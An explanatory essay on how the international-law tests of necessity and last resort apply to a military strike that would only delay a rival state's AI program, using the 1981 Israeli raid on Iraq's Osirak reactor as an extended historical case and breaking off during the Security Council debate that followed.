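# Necessity and Last Resort When a Strike Would Only Delay an AI Program

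## What must a state show before it may use force in self-defence?

International law lets a state use force in self-defence only when no peaceful means would stop the attack, a rule known as necessity. Under the part of the rule called last resort, the state must have tried the peaceful alternatives or be able to show that they were unavailable or bound to fail. The rule developed around conflicts involving ships, armies and missiles, and it is hard to apply to a strike on another state's artificial intelligence (AI) program. Suppose a government fears that a rival will one day attack it with the help of a powerful AI system, so it bombs the data center where the rival trains its models. The rival can order new chips and move the work to another site, and it still has the trained model if it kept a copy elsewhere. The bombing may have delayed the rival by only a few months. The government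 must then explain why force was the only option when it did not end the danger, and why peaceful means could not have achieved the same delay.

### The Charter and the armed attack

The basic rules are in the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs. Under Article 2(4), members must refrain from the threat or use of force against one another. "Force" here means armed or physical force. Proposals to include economic pressure failed during the drafting, according to the International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018). So a state that bombs a rival's chips has used force, but a state that cuts off the rival's chip supply has not, though it may have broken some other rule.

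The Charter leaves two exceptions to its ban on force. The Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself under Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures that peace requires, and a resolution that merely condemns the attacker does not end it. The defending state must also report its action to the Council immediately. Failing to report does not by itself make the action unlawful, but other states can treat the failure as evidence that the state was not acting in self-defence.

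An armed attack is narrower than a use of force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, reserved the term for the "most grave" forms of force, which it distinguished from the rest by their "scale and effects". It found that giving weapons to rebels in another country fell below this threshold. The distinction is meant to keep every small clash from entitling a state to respond with force. Some governments object that it invites states to bully others just below the threshold. The Association's committee thought the threshold was fairly low in practice, and that most uses of force likely to cause casualties or significant property damage would cross it.

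Whether an attack counts as an armed attack does not depend on the type of weapon. The Court took that view in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (Chris O'Meara, 2025) applies it to cyber operations, which can be armed attacks even without bombs or missiles, although no clear test separates the operations that qualify from those that do not. By the same logic, an attack that a state carried out with an AI system would count if its effects were grave enough. Building the system is not a use of force, so a state that strikes an AI program will nearly always be responding to an attack that has not begun.

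A state must also prove the facts on which it bases its claim of self-defence. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) ruled on US navy attacks on Iranian oil installations in the Persian Gulf. One attack came four days after a mine struck an American warship, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, in April 1988 and injured ten sailors. The United States had to prove that Iran laid the mine. Its main evidence was that other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers matching known Iranian ones. The Court, which noted that Iran and Iraq were both laying mines at the time, called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A government trying to prove what a rival meant to do with an unfinished AI model would seldom have evidence as strong as matching serial numbers.

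### Attacks that have not begun

The word "occurs" in Article 51 seems to rule out striking first. Lawyers have argued about it since 1945, partly because the equally official French text covers a state that "est l'objet d'une agression armée" (is the object of armed aggression), which leaves a little more room for a first strike. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, distinguishes pre-emptive self-defence, which is force against an imminent armed attack, from preventive self-defence, which is force against a possible future attack that is not imminent. Governments do not keep to these labels. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States promised to act "preemptively" even where the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain, which O'Meara would class as prevention.

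Almost no states support preventive self-defence. The Bush administration advocated it after the attacks of September 2001, and Israel is the only other state whose practice clearly backs it. Britain has rejected it, as has the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half the world's states. In 2016 the White House went back to requiring an imminent attack. The Court has never ruled on the doctrine by name, but in a 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in the Congo it held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's limits.

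States and scholars disagree about pre-emptive self-defence. The United States, Britain and Australia claim the right and have explained how they understand it. O'Meara counts Estonia, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and Turkey among the other states that have recently asserted or recognised it, and most scholars now accept some narrow version. A large group of states has consistently opposed it. The Belgian lawyer Tom Ruys surveyed state practice in 2010 and could not identify such a right in existing law. The Court has twice declined to give a view. The International Law Association's committee wrote only that "there may be reason to accept" it against a specific imminent attack that objective signs confirm, and O'Meara in 2025 still described its place in the law as uncertain.

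A state that bombs an AI program to stop a future attack relies on a disputed right even if the attack is imminent. If the attack is not imminent, the state relies on a right that nearly every other government rejects.

### What necessity requires

The usual source for necessity is a quarrel about a ship. In 1837 British forces, who were fighting rebels in Canada, crossed into American territory and burned the *Caroline*, an American vessel. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote to British diplomats in 1841 and 1842 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, Webster added, what Britain did "must be limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". People often quote the first phrase as a description of the attack that a state fears. O’Meara points out that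 Webster's adjectives belong to the necessity, and that the British may in fact have been responding to an attack already under way. Modern lawyers do not treat Webster's words as the exact law, but they do take the main elements of necessity from them. (The plea of necessity, an excuse that a state may offer for breaking an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent peril, is a different doctrine with an unhelpfully similar name.)

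In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice called it well established that self-defence covers only measures "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it". It repeated in the nuclear weapons opinion that both conditions are customary law, meaning that they bind states whether or not a treaty mentions them. In *Oil Platforms* the United States relied on a 1955 treaty with Iran that allowed measures necessary to protect essential security interests, and asked for "a measure of discretion" in deciding in good faith what those were. The Court replied that necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for such discretion. A government's honest belief that it had to strike is therefore not enough to show necessity.

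A state must show above all that it had no reasonable alternative to force. On O'Meara's account, either it must have tried peaceful measures and failed, or such measures must have been infeasible or unable to stop the attack on their own. It need not try peaceful measures as a formality. The International Law Association's committee gives the example of a continuing barrage of missiles, when there is no time to explore anything else and no point in doing so. A state may also negotiate while it uses force, but if peaceful means alone would have stopped the attack, the force was unlawful. Roberto Ago similarly wrote in a 1980 report for the UN's International Law Commission that a state has no justification for using armed force if it could have achieved the same result without it.

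The alternatives on O'Meara's list include diplomacy, police work, formal dispute settlement, Security Council action, retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) and steps the defender takes to protect itself. For example, force may be unnecessary if a state can close the hole in its network through which a cyberattack would come. How well an alternative has to work is less clear. The Chatham House Principles, which Elizabeth Wilmshurst published in 2006, require it to be practical and likely to be effective, but that wording becomes contentious when force itself would only postpone the danger.

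The state must also choose targets that each serve the defensive purpose, which in principle means military targets connected with the source of the attack. O'Meara treats this requirement, usually called target necessity, as part of necessity. It applies in addition to the separate laws of war that protect civilians.

In the Oil Platforms case, the United States argued that Iran used the platforms to collect intelligence on passing ships, relay military messages and launch helicopters and small boats. Iran admitted keeping a few soldiers and some equipment on one group of platforms, but said they were there to defend against Iraq. The Court was not persuaded by the American account of that group, and noted that the United States had no such evidence for the platforms it attacked in 1988. It also held that the attacks would have failed the necessity test even if the American account were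 right (English text on WorldCourts). The United States had often complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no sign that it had ever complained about the platforms, which did not suggest that it saw attacking them as necessary. American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity", without having previously identified it as a military target.

The Court's reasoning on necessity depended on the link between the platforms and the attacks on shipping. It did not rely on the length of the delay, though Iran said the 1988 attack stopped production at one complex for four years. A government that bombed a commercial data center would face similar questions about what the building was for and whether the attacker had ever raised the matter with the owner's government.

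The defending state makes the first assessment of all this because nobody else can make it in time, but its assessment is not final. O'Meara describes a judgment that is subjective at first, made from the victim's point of view, and becomes objective when a court or (more likely) other governments and international organisations review it. Evidence therefore matters even for a state that never expects to go to court. The International Law Association's committee observed that governments may later have to give proof of necessity to the Security Council or elsewhere.

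### Imminence as a stand-in for necessity

On the traditional view, a state may pre-empt an attack only if it is "imminent" in the ordinary sense of about to happen. Britain, the United States and Australia now consider factors besides timing when they judge imminence. In speeches in 2016 and 2017, their senior law officers adopted a list that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem drew up for attacks by terrorist groups. It includes how near and how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender is likely to get another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

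The last of these factors is the basis of the last-window argument, that a state must use force now because a later strike could no longer stop the threat. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber warfare, bases the test on whether a state that held back at that moment could still defend itself effectively once the attack started. The number of days or months left before the attack is not decisive.

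O'Meara calls this broader reading "contextual imminence" and argues that it is the same test as necessity. To apply it, a lawyer has to ask whether there is an identifiable future attack, whether the chance to stop it is about to disappear, and whether anything short of force would work, which the necessity test already requires. Imminence therefore "does no additional or independent legal work", and the lawyer only has to decide whether force is the one reasonable option at that moment.

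Noam Lubell, who was also the rapporteur of the Association's committee, treats imminence and necessity as separate requirements. On his view, an attack can be imminent while diplomacy could still prevent it, and self-defence then fails for lack of necessity. O'Meara would answer that such an attack was never imminent. Both views make force unlawful in that case, but they can lead to different results when the attack is distant and the opportunity to stop it is closing. The state has to wait if imminence is purely about time, whereas on a contextual reading the attack's distance in time does not by itself rule out force. Any lawful strike on an AI program well before an attack would have to rest on the contextual reading. O'Meara doubts that this reading is the law today, and the support of three states, even powerful ones, is unlikely to create a customary rule.

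Several scholars suspect that contextual imminence lets prevention back in, "through the back door" in Victor Kattan's phrase, and James Green worries about "eye-of-the-beholder discretion". O'Meara concedes that the border is not entirely clear, but still rules out force against latent threats, however grave, meaning dangers that have not yet taken the form of an identifiable attack. One reason is that self-defence exists to stop an armed attack, so the state must be able to point to a future one. Neither hostile speeches nor the prospect that a rival will acquire weapons of mass destruction amounts to such an attack. Another reason is that the further off an attack lies, the harder it is to show that it is probable. A longer interval also leaves more time for the rival to change course, talks to succeed or the Security Council to act, which makes it less plausible that the state faces an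 emergency it cannot reverse.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, claiming that it had to strike before the reactor went "hot". O'Meara argues that this claim fails even on a generous reading of imminence, because the reactor was not yet operating and Israel still had peaceful options, including the Security Council, which later condemned the strike unanimously.

The arguments from evidence and from time would both be weaker if an AI program could go from training a model to using it in an attack within weeks, but the requirement of an identifiable attack would be just as strong. Marko Milanovic, whose view of imminence is close to O'Meara's, looks for an attacker that has committed itself to an aggressive course and will not stop unless someone intervenes. A government training a powerful model has committed itself to having the model, but not necessarily to using it aggressively.

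Past attacks by an enemy can help a state show that another is coming. States seldom rely on anticipation alone and usually cite such attacks, as Britain did when it killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State group, with a drone in Syria in 2015. Two states that are rivals in AI but have never fought each other would have no such record.

Some lawyers would relax the rule further. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), Oakley, then a serving US Army lawyer, agrees that necessity is the real test and concludes that imminence is relevant but not required. Oakley argues that a minor border skirmish may be imminent and call for no response, while some threats that are not imminent may call for one. Oakley would let states defend such action, including action to relieve humanitarian crises when a veto blocks the Security Council, so long as they can plausibly tie it to national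 security. O'Meara merges imminence into necessity but still requires an identifiable armed attack, whereas Oakley would give considerable weight to a plausible security interest. O'Meara's version better fits the Court's rulings on perceived security interests and discretion.

### Necessity and proportionality

Defensive force must also be proportionate, which means that it may not exceed what is needed to stop the attack. Arguments often merge this condition with necessity, but in *Oil Platforms* the Court addressed them separately. It found that the American attack of October 1987 was not a necessary response to a missile that had hit the tanker *Sea Isle City*, but that it might have been proportionate had it been necessary. It found the attack of April 1988 neither necessary nor proportionate. That attack was part of a larger operation in which the US navy also destroyed two Iranian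 frigates and several other vessels and aircraft, in response to one mine, from an unidentified source, that had killed nobody.

### The parts of an AI program

An AI program consists of equipment, files and people. The equipment includes chips, which are specialised processors that developers install by the thousand in data centers, and the buildings, cooling and very large electricity supply the chips need. The processing capacity of the chips is known as compute. Training a model can occupy them for weeks or months and produces the model weights, a file of numbers that is enough to run the model on any suitable chips. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which an interrupted run can resume. The program also relies on code, training data and knowledge of what works and what does not, a good deal of which its researchers and engineers carry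 in their heads. A bomb can destroy the chips, buildings and power equipment, which stand at a fixed address, but copies of the weights, checkpoints and code stored in another city would survive, and the staff may not be in the building.

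## Did the attack on Osirak delay Iraq's bomb or speed it up?

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16 fighters destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that French and Italian engineers were building for Iraq outside Baghdad. People who argue that bombing can delay a weapons program still cite the raid. Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least a decade (Fields 2025, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*), and Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing". The American security scholar Richard Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, found no evidence that it delayed Iraq's weapons program and thought it might have sped the program up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced that program onto a slower technical route.

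This dispute is hard to settle because it requires comparing when Iraq would have had a bomb without the raid with when it would have had one after it. Historians have to estimate both dates, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's program before it built a bomb.

### The reactor and the raid

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to seek nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites. Around the end of 1974, it began negotiating with France to buy a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), recounts that France declined but agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor and a much smaller training reactor beside it. The French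 named the large one Osirak, after its design type (Osiris) and its buyer. In September 1975, Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", despite its declared purpose.

Israel tried for several years to stop the project by other means. Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, lists them in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Israeli diplomats urged France to cancel the sale, and officials leaked alarming accounts of the reactor to the press. In April 1979 saboteurs set off explosions in a French warehouse that damaged but did not destroy the reactor core awaiting shipment there. Assassins killed three scientists who worked on the project. In October 1980 the prime minister, Menachem Begin, proposed an air strike to his security cabinet. The deputy prime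 minister, the head of military intelligence and others questioned whether Iraq could build a weapon at all, but Begin got his way. He wanted to attack before the reactor started up so that the bombs would not scatter radioactive material.

The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Most of the 150 French and Italian technicians at the site had the day off, according to Kroeger (1981), in *Recap of Israel’s Attack on Iraq’s Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*. The bombs wrecked the containment vessel and the control room above ground, but many of the underground components suffered little or no damage, according to the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). The uranium fuel also survived. IAEA inspectors who visited in November 1981 found all 39 fuel assemblies that France had delivered, containing about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.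 Their findings appeared in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, alongside an article by Hans Gruemm, the agency's head of safeguards.

### Two routes to a bomb

In planning its inspections, the IAEA assumed that 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a nuclear weapon.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons inside a running reactor. Workers then have to remove the irradiated uranium, dissolve it behind heavy shielding and separate out the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

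Uranium enrichment doesn't require a reactor. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and an enrichment plant raises that share to around 90 percent. One method spins uranium gas in very fast centrifuges. Another, electromagnetic isotope separation, uses magnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest. Both methods are difficult and expensive, but a state can divide the equipment among several buildings and hide it.

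Osirak's fuel also seemed to offer Iraq a shortcut to a bomb, because France had already enriched the uranium to 93 percent. But France had sent only about half of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA thought a bomb would take. In July 1980 a French official also told American diplomats that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, without Iraq's knowledge, and that this made it unusable in weapons. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions*, reported the conversation when the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published the American cable. The Archive could not establish whether France had told Israel about the irradiation, according to its introduction to the documents, which appears in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

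The official probably overstated the effect. Irradiated fuel is radioactive and takes longer to turn into bomb material, but Iraqi scientists tried to use this fuel for a weapon in 1990.

### How much plutonium Osirak could have made

Osirak used ordinary water to slow its neutrons, and reactors of this kind have few neutrons to spare for making plutonium. To make a useful quantity, Iraq would have had to place extra uranium in the core, or surround the core with a blanket of uranium, and then run the reactor hard. Estimates of the yearly plutonium output vary by a factor of 25. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who in 2004 published what Reiter considers the best-argued defence of the raid.

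| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in vacant core positions | about 1 kg | *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | about 2 kg | Reiter |
| France | about 4 kg | Reiter |
| Israel | about 8 kg | Reiter |
| CIA, uranium blanket around the core | up to 10 kg | *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* |
| IAEA, best possible arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | Gruemm |
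| Jeremy Tamsett | 25 kg | Reiter |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from different assumptions about how openly Iraq would have cheated. The IAEA's figure is high because Gruemm was describing the most the reactor could physically produce. Producing that much would have taken several cores' worth of fuel a year, which Iraq could get only from France. The CIA thought a blanket would be very hard to build without the French or the IAEA noticing. Without a blanket, Iraq would have needed several years to collect enough plutonium for a single device. The US Congressional Research Service, which assumed that Iraq evaded every inspection, still thought one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

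Mahdi Obeidi, one of the Iraqi scientists whose memoirs Reiter used, recalled that the reactor also had flaws in its aluminium pipes that would have cost some $25 million to repair.

Iraq also needed somewhere to reprocess the uranium. Betts goes too far in arguing that the raid was "practically superfluous" because Iraq had made no move toward building a reprocessing plant. Italy had finished a radiochemistry laboratory for Iraq in 1978, and inspectors later learned that Iraqi scientists had used such facilities to separate three batches of plutonium, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The batches totaled about five grams, roughly a thousandth of what a bomb needs. Iraq was learning the chemistry but was a long way from having a plant large enough to handle Osirak's output.

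### Inspectors, technicians and the fuel supply

Those who think the raid delayed Iraq's bomb by a decade must assume that Iraq could have made plutonium in secret, or openly without anyone stopping it. When the reactor was bombed, the IAEA was inspecting it only two or three times a year, which Gruemm defended by saying there was too little fuel on site for a bomb. He planned inspections every two weeks once more fuel arrived, with tamper-proof cameras recording between visits. Iraq had also agreed that French staff would stay at the reactor through 1989, and they were filing daily reports.

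Reiter writes that to secretly make enough plutonium for one weapon, workers would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have had to shut the reactor down, rearrange the core to hide what they had done and falsify the operating records. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, called the idea "delusional". Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote in 1998 with the former inspector David Albright that Iraqi officials had believed they could get past the cameras and inspectors, but in 2003 he conceded that it was "difficult to cheat using that reactor".

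Iraq's critics had evidence that inspections could fail. Iranian aircraft bombed Tuwaitha, the reactor site, in September 1980, soon after the Iran–Iraq War began, and Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for some months on safety grounds. When the inspectors returned in January 1981, they worked at night under a blackout, partly by flashlight. They still accounted for all the fuel, and some French technicians had stayed at the site throughout.

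Yuval Ne'eman, an Israeli physicist, accepted that the safeguards were good as long as Iraq respected them, but objected that Iraq could leave the treaty at three months' notice and expel the inspectors. Gruemm conceded that detection is not enough by itself and that the main deterrent is the punishment a state expects afterwards. But expelling the foreigners would also have ended Iraq's fuel supply. France had promised to withhold fresh fuel if it found evidence of misuse, and Khadduri wrote that Iraq could not have run the reactor on its own with the small amount it was allowed to hold. Iraq's dependence on French fuel would therefore have stopped it even if it no longer cared about being caught.

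France was also changing the fuel. In the late 1970s it developed Caramel, a fuel enriched to only about 7 percent, which cannot itself be the core of a weapon. Iraq at first refused it. By January 1982 France was insisting on it for any rebuilt reactor, according to JTA's *France Places Conditions on Reconstructing Iraq’s Nuke Reactor* (1982). Some writers credit the raid with this change. Reiter found no solid evidence for that and suggests François Mitterrand's election as French president, a month before the raid, may explain it as well.

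### Iraq's weapons effort before the raid

Even so, Iraqi records that American forces captured after 2003 show that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Hamza wrote that in December 1979 Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a bomb.

The scientists were not in a position to carry out such an order. Saddam had imprisoned two of the most senior, Hussain al-Shahristani for alleged links to a banned party and Jafar Dhia Jafar after he complained about al-Shahristani's arrest. The war with Iran was using up money. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Jafar and others after 2003, concluded that Iraq's pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized" on the eve of the raid. Iraq lacked the larger, uninspected facilities and the consistent direction from the top that a serious effort would have needed.

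Recent archival work complicates this account. Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz, in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), write that Iraq made critical progress in 1979 and 1980 with French and Italian technology. In July 1979, American diplomats told Italy they strongly believed Iraq was seeking a nuclear capability. The two accounts are compatible if the progress was mostly in buying equipment, which a foreign supplier could deliver even if no one in Baghdad had a plan to use it in a weapon.

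### The secret program after 1981

Saddam had Jafar back at work by September 1981. He told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent, and that the goal from then on was to recover from the bombing and build a weapon in secret. In a 2010 article that the New Statesman quoted, Braut-Hegghammer dates the covert program to that month and describes an organisation with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate. According to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), the American scholar Colin Kahl similarly argued that the raid strengthened Saddam's resolve and gave the scientists a chance to organise the program better.

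Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the advice of Jafar, who reportedly told Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak lay in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, hide heat sources from satellites and build walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving the rest of the structure standing. Iraq also studied putting reactors underground to protect them from air attack, but found it too expensive (United Nations, 1996).

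The deception fooled the CIA. In June 1983, nearly two years after Jafar's return, its analysts still had not identified a nuclear weapon program in Iraq or a team designing a weapon. They noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, and thought it could not produce bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help. But they expected the material to come from a reactor, and Iraq had turned to enrichment.

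The raid caused the switch. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, as reporting that the loss of Osirak and the failure to replace it had "compelled" Iraq to pursue more secret enrichment by the mid-1980s. Iraqi scientists worked on several methods at once, mainly centrifuges and electromagnetic separation. Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and a separation facility from Yugoslavia, and got uranium ore from domestic mines and from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. The CIA had predicted in *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq* (1981) that suppliers would become warier after Saddam publicly called for an Arab bomb. France declined to rebuild the reactor, but Iraq's other purchases went ahead.

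Iraq kept a small plutonium effort going. In 1985 it began Project 182, a plan to build a 40-megawatt reactor on its own, partly with pumps, heat exchangers and generators salvaged from Osirak. It abandoned the project in 1988, apparently to free resources for enrichment work, and the IAEA later judged that the reactor had never got beyond theoretical studies.

Iraq's nuclear program plainly grew a great deal after the raid, but nobody has produced a reliable count. Reiter gives the best-known figures, an increase from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. He took them from a television interview with Hamza and from Jafar's memoir, and he warns about Hamza in an endnote. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had defected, called Hamza a "professional liar", and Albright came to think that Hamza exaggerated. A thesis by Peter Ford, excerpted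 in History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), cites Hamza for a staff of 12,000 within six years and for the claim that Iraqi scientists salvaged 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium from the rubble, twice as much as the inspectors had counted. +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi* notes that the journalist Bob Woodward put the number of people in a secret program code-named PC3 at 5,000.

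It is also unclear how much of the growth the raid caused. Fields describes progress between 1981 and 1987 as fitful, with organisational and scientific problems. Iraq later said it had formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988, although related work started earlier. By then the war with Iran had given Saddam other reasons to want a bomb, and the end of the war that year freed money to pay for one. Part of the $10 billion may therefore reflect decisions he made long after the raid.

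Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, argued that Iraq's nuclear program was "never fully resumed" after the raid. The secret program contradicts this claim, which The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* called deeply misleading at best.

### How close Iraq was by 1991

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a plant with a thousand. Jafar estimated that the plant would have been ready in 1993 or 1994, and that Iraq would by then have had enough material for one bomb. Albright, who also counted the electromagnetic program, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for about three more each year by 1997.

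After the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam ordered a faster method. His scientists planned to take the roughly 12 kilograms of French fuel that had survived the raid and combine it with another 14 kilograms of uranium, which they would first enrich from 80 to 93 percent in about 50 centrifuges. Some UN inspectors thought this could have produced an explosive device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because the scientists had not yet built the centrifuges or mastered the uranium compound that feeds them.

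Iraq also had to build the bomb itself. In early 1991 its scientists still had not finished the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that starts the chain reaction, and they had no warhead small enough for a missile. They would have faced these problems with either plutonium or uranium, so Reiter thinks Iraq would probably not have had a weapon by 1991 even if Israel had left Osirak alone.

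Betts writes that Iraq was "very close" in 1990 and might have had a bomb if Saddam had waited another year to invade Kuwait. That timeline is at the short end of the evidence and seems to depend on the emergency plan. Ramberg puts the bomb within a few years and Fields in the mid-to-late 1990s, while Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq stood on the threshold despite gross inefficiencies. The best estimate is probably two to four years from the start of the Gulf War, plus some time for the design problems.

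In 1991 the United States and its allies bombed every Iraqi nuclear site they knew of. Inspectors who went in after the war found and dismantled a large network that Western intelligence had missed.

### Iraq without the raid

These estimates let us check the claim that the raid delayed Iraq's bomb by a decade. If Iraq was on course after the raid to have enough material for a bomb in about 1994, a ten-year delay means that without the raid it would have had a bomb in about 1984. Osirak had not started up when it was bombed in June 1981. To meet the 1984 date, Iraq would have had to get the reactor running, make several kilograms of plutonium at something like the Israeli rate, hide this from the French or do without their help, and build a reprocessing plant. It would then have had to solve, with a staff of a few hundred, design problems that a staff of thousands had not solved by 1991.

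Hamza thought the raid delayed Iraq and said that without it Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990. Compared with Jafar's date of 1993 or 1994, that implies a delay of three or four years. Reiter thinks this overstates the delay, because Hamza's date assumes that a much smaller program would have made its discoveries faster.

Tamsett makes a better argument for delay, which does not depend on Osirak being able to supply material for a bomb. He points out that the raid pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, which was harder, and that the money spent on enrichment might otherwise have paid for secret plutonium reactors. If Saddam was determined to have a bomb even without the raid, this change set Iraq back. Reiter replies that Iraq began Project 182 only because it had lost Osirak, so without the raid it would have taken some years to commit to a secret reactor. Hamza implied that the plans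 predated the raid, but Iraqi officials told UN inspectors otherwise.

Reiter and Betts's argument also has a difficulty. If Iraq had kept Osirak and the inspectors had done their job, Saddam would eventually have seen that he was getting no plutonium and might have started a secret program then. Reiter accepts this possibility and answers that the raid only brought the secret program on sooner. How much sooner depends on what Saddam would have done in the middle of a war with Iran, with his best physicist in prison, and no document settles that.

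The Iraqi sources support the doubts about the reactor. Khadduri, Obeidi and (in his later account) Hamza all thought it badly suited to making a bomb, and according to American documents published in 2021, France had quietly treated the fuel. The Iraqi sources are weaker evidence of Saddam's intentions. Khadduri claims that the weapons program began only after the raid, but Reiter thinks this is probably an overstatement, and former weapons scientists have an interest in an account that makes Israel responsible for their work. The captured records also count against Khadduri's claim, because they show Saddam talking before 1981 about the need for a bomb.

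Braut-Hegghammer's account fits this evidence best, since it allows for a leader who wanted the weapon and a program unable to produce it. Her two findings rest on different comparisons. The raid sped Iraq up compared with the disorganised effort it was making in 1981, but slowed it down compared with a determined plutonium effort, which Iraq had not begun. She gave more weight to the first finding, and thought the raid mattered most for the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, report that she also regarded Iraq as a unique case and warned against using it to predict the effect of attacking another state's program.

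### Delaying a capability and strengthening the will

In August 1981, weeks after the raid, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the bombing had temporarily set back Iraq's nuclear research by limiting its access to material and technology. It also judged that the raid might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in eventually getting a weapon. The damage was visible from the air, and the CIA thought France would need one to three years to rebuild Osirak. Iraq's increased interest showed in decisions about people and money that Saddam made in secret, and outsiders learned its extent only after 1991.

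Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, accepts that the raid only delayed Saddam's bomb, but defends it as "just enough of a delay to prevent him from ever acquiring one", because the Gulf War came before Saddam could finish. If the raid did cause a delay, this is a fair description of what happened. But the delay was valuable only because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981. If he had not invaded in 1990, the larger program he built after the raid would probably have given him a bomb within a few years.

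A strike may also force a state to give up its program if the state lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. For this reason, Ramberg treats Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor as an exception to the pattern in Iraq. Iraq did have that capacity, mostly in its trained people. The bombs missed nearly all of them, and Jafar, who went on to run the secret program, got out of detention because of the raid.

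## Have states accepted delay as a reason to strike?

Israel told the Security Council in 1981 that it had removed a mortal danger, and in 2025 the United States told it that the aim was to eliminate Iran's nuclear program. Both governments argued that diplomacy had failed, and Israel added that it would soon have lost its chance to act. Neither asked the Council to accept a strike that would only postpone the danger. The Council unanimously condemned the 1981 raid. It was more divided over Iran, but few governments endorsed the legal case for bombing.

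### The Security Council debate of June 1981

Israel's ambassador to the UN, Yehuda Blum, presented his government's case on 12 June 1981, five days after the raid on Osirak. According to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (1981), Blum invoked Article 51 and said that Israel had first tried diplomacy, which "bore no fruit". Israel had asked the European suppliers to stop helping Iraq, asked other friendly governments to press the suppliers, and raised the matter in the General Assembly. Blum said that several of Iraq's neighbours had also complained to the suppliers, without success.

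Blum then made, in effect, a last-window argument. He said that Osirak would start up within weeks, by early September at the latest, and that bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. He concluded that Israel had waited until the "eleventh hour".

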